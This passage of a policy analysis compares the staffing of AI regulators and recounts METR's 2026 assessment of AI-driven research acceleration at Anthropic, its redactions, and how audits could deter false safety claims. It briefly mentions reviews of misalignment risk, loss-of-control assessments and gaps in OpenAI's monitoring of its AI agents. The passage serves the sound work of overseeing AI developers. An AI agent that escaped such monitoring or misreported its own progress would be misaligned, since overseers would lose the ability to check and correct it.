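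California's Office of Emergency Services prepares for earthquakes and wildfires and also runs the state's cybersecurity centre, so some of its staff understand how computer intrusions work. There seems to be no public figure for how many of them read AI developers' filings. New York's office has apparently not published a staffing plan. Its parent department has long examined banks and has had a cybersecurity division since 2019.

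New York can charge developers for the office's costs. The Digital Services Act similarly lets the Commission charge very large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision, but the AI Act does not appear to let it charge model providers.

| Body | Staff | Money | Technical experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 in 2026, including over 40 on safety | €46.5 million (2025 report) | Mostly technical safety unit; no publicly known Article 92 test |
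| California Office of Emergency Services | No public figure for AI | No public figure for AI | Cybersecurity incidents |
| New York's new office | Not yet operating | Charges developers | Parent department examines banks and their cybersecurity |
| Commerce Department | No public figure for AI surveys | Bureau: about $191 million; CAISI's predecessor: up to $10 million (both 2024) | Bureau runs surveys; CAISI tests models |
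| UK AI Security Institute, for comparison | About 250, including 90 technical (August 2025) | Started with £100 million | Tests models, with no power to insist |

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It interviewed about 15 employees and received the company's forecasts for a future model, along with internal data on the stages of training, the computation each stage used and the scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing this access as unprecedented. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

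METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and gradable results. These team members would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

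The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not the choice of models. Other analysis methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

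Access to the scores of Anthropic's newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration in its progress more plausible. An outsider who could test only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with one strong model, Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain.

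Some of the data would have misled an inexperienced reader. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. An official who got that answer to a questionnaire might conclude either that progress was 12 times as fast or that the staff were exaggerating. Both could be wrong, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

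1. A model's capabilities depend on both training computation and better methods. If computation grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments to find those methods. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work $2^2$ to $3^2$, or four to nine, times as fast.
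3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure up to perhaps ten.

The poll is still weak evidence, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. But the two numbers don't contradict each other.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

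Anthropic could defend the public sentence as accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace, and readers of the public report could not tell how close the company thought it was to that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its share sale, based on what it expected from future models. METR's report may have influenced that wording, though Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

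Reviewers with less access found different kinds of faults. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but they will rarely discover records that the company left out.

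A separate METR review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

### What a legal power would have added

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers that it had seen important evidence it could not describe, but readers have to trust METR about what that evidence showed. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report either, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

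On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Commons committees can formally call for papers, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666, and the company's headquarters are in California.

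The AI Office is in a stronger position. Providers must assess the risk of losing control of their models, so the Office could argue that it needs the redacted material to check compliance, and the company could not refuse merely because the material is secret. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. In either case officials would probably keep the details confidential, so the public would still have to rely on someone's judgement, but no longer only on that of an organisation whose access the company controls.

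A legal power could also have filled two gaps in the assessment. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Officials could have demanded the job logs and finished the check. METR also neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The AI Office could request that access under Article 92, although the company might object that the Act exempts models in testing.

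Officials could not demand that researchers be willing to explain their work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the same files but without comparable staff would have had little basis for choosing between those interpretations, and employees questioned with a company lawyer in the room might have volunteered less.

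*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The assessment answers part of this argument, since METR publicly criticised how Anthropic had described its own progress. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, a worry that an official with a statutory right to access would not have.

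METR also disclosed the kind of close tie to a developer that government evaluators would risk too. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team has company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

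### Paperwork or a credible threat

Christoph warns that the AI Act could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without giving anyone useful information about safety. This is likely if the regulator is understaffed, because companies soon learn that nobody follows up on their answers. The opposing view is that even rare checks improve every report, since no company knows which of its statements officials will examine.

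Suppose frontier developers make 250 important safety claims a year between them, and the AI Office examines 32 at random as closely as METR examined Anthropic's. If each examination exposes a false claim half the time, the chance of catching any particular lie is

$$0.5 \times \frac{32}{250} = 6.4\%$$

That chance is just above the 5.6% at which the maximum EU fine would deter the developer in the earlier example, but far below the 38% needed if the Commission fined it at the rate it applied to Facebook. With only ten examinations a year, the chance falls to 2%. Tips from employees would help the Office choose what to examine better than it could at random. So a few dozen capable people could deter much of the lying, but only if companies expected very large fines.

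The Commission's early record under the Digital Services Act supports both views. The Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. None of the early cases led to a fine within the first year. But Christoph argues that the Commission's requests and preliminary findings made platforms take the law more seriously.

The clearest example came in April 2024, when TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users in vouchers for watching videos. The Commission gave the company 24 hours to produce the risk assessment that the law required before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. Two days later TikTok suspended them itself, and by August it had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

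X resisted, and its case took almost two years. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public database of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. The platforms published their first full set of risk assessments in late 2024, and civil society groups complained that these contained too little data to show whether the companies' safety measures worked.

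The Commission's platform team also had more people than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases. It could see most of these violations from outside, since anyone could download TikTok's app or look at a checkmark on X. Outsiders can't see that a test result is missing from an AI developer's report, so the AI Office would have to find the result in the company's records before it could threaten action.
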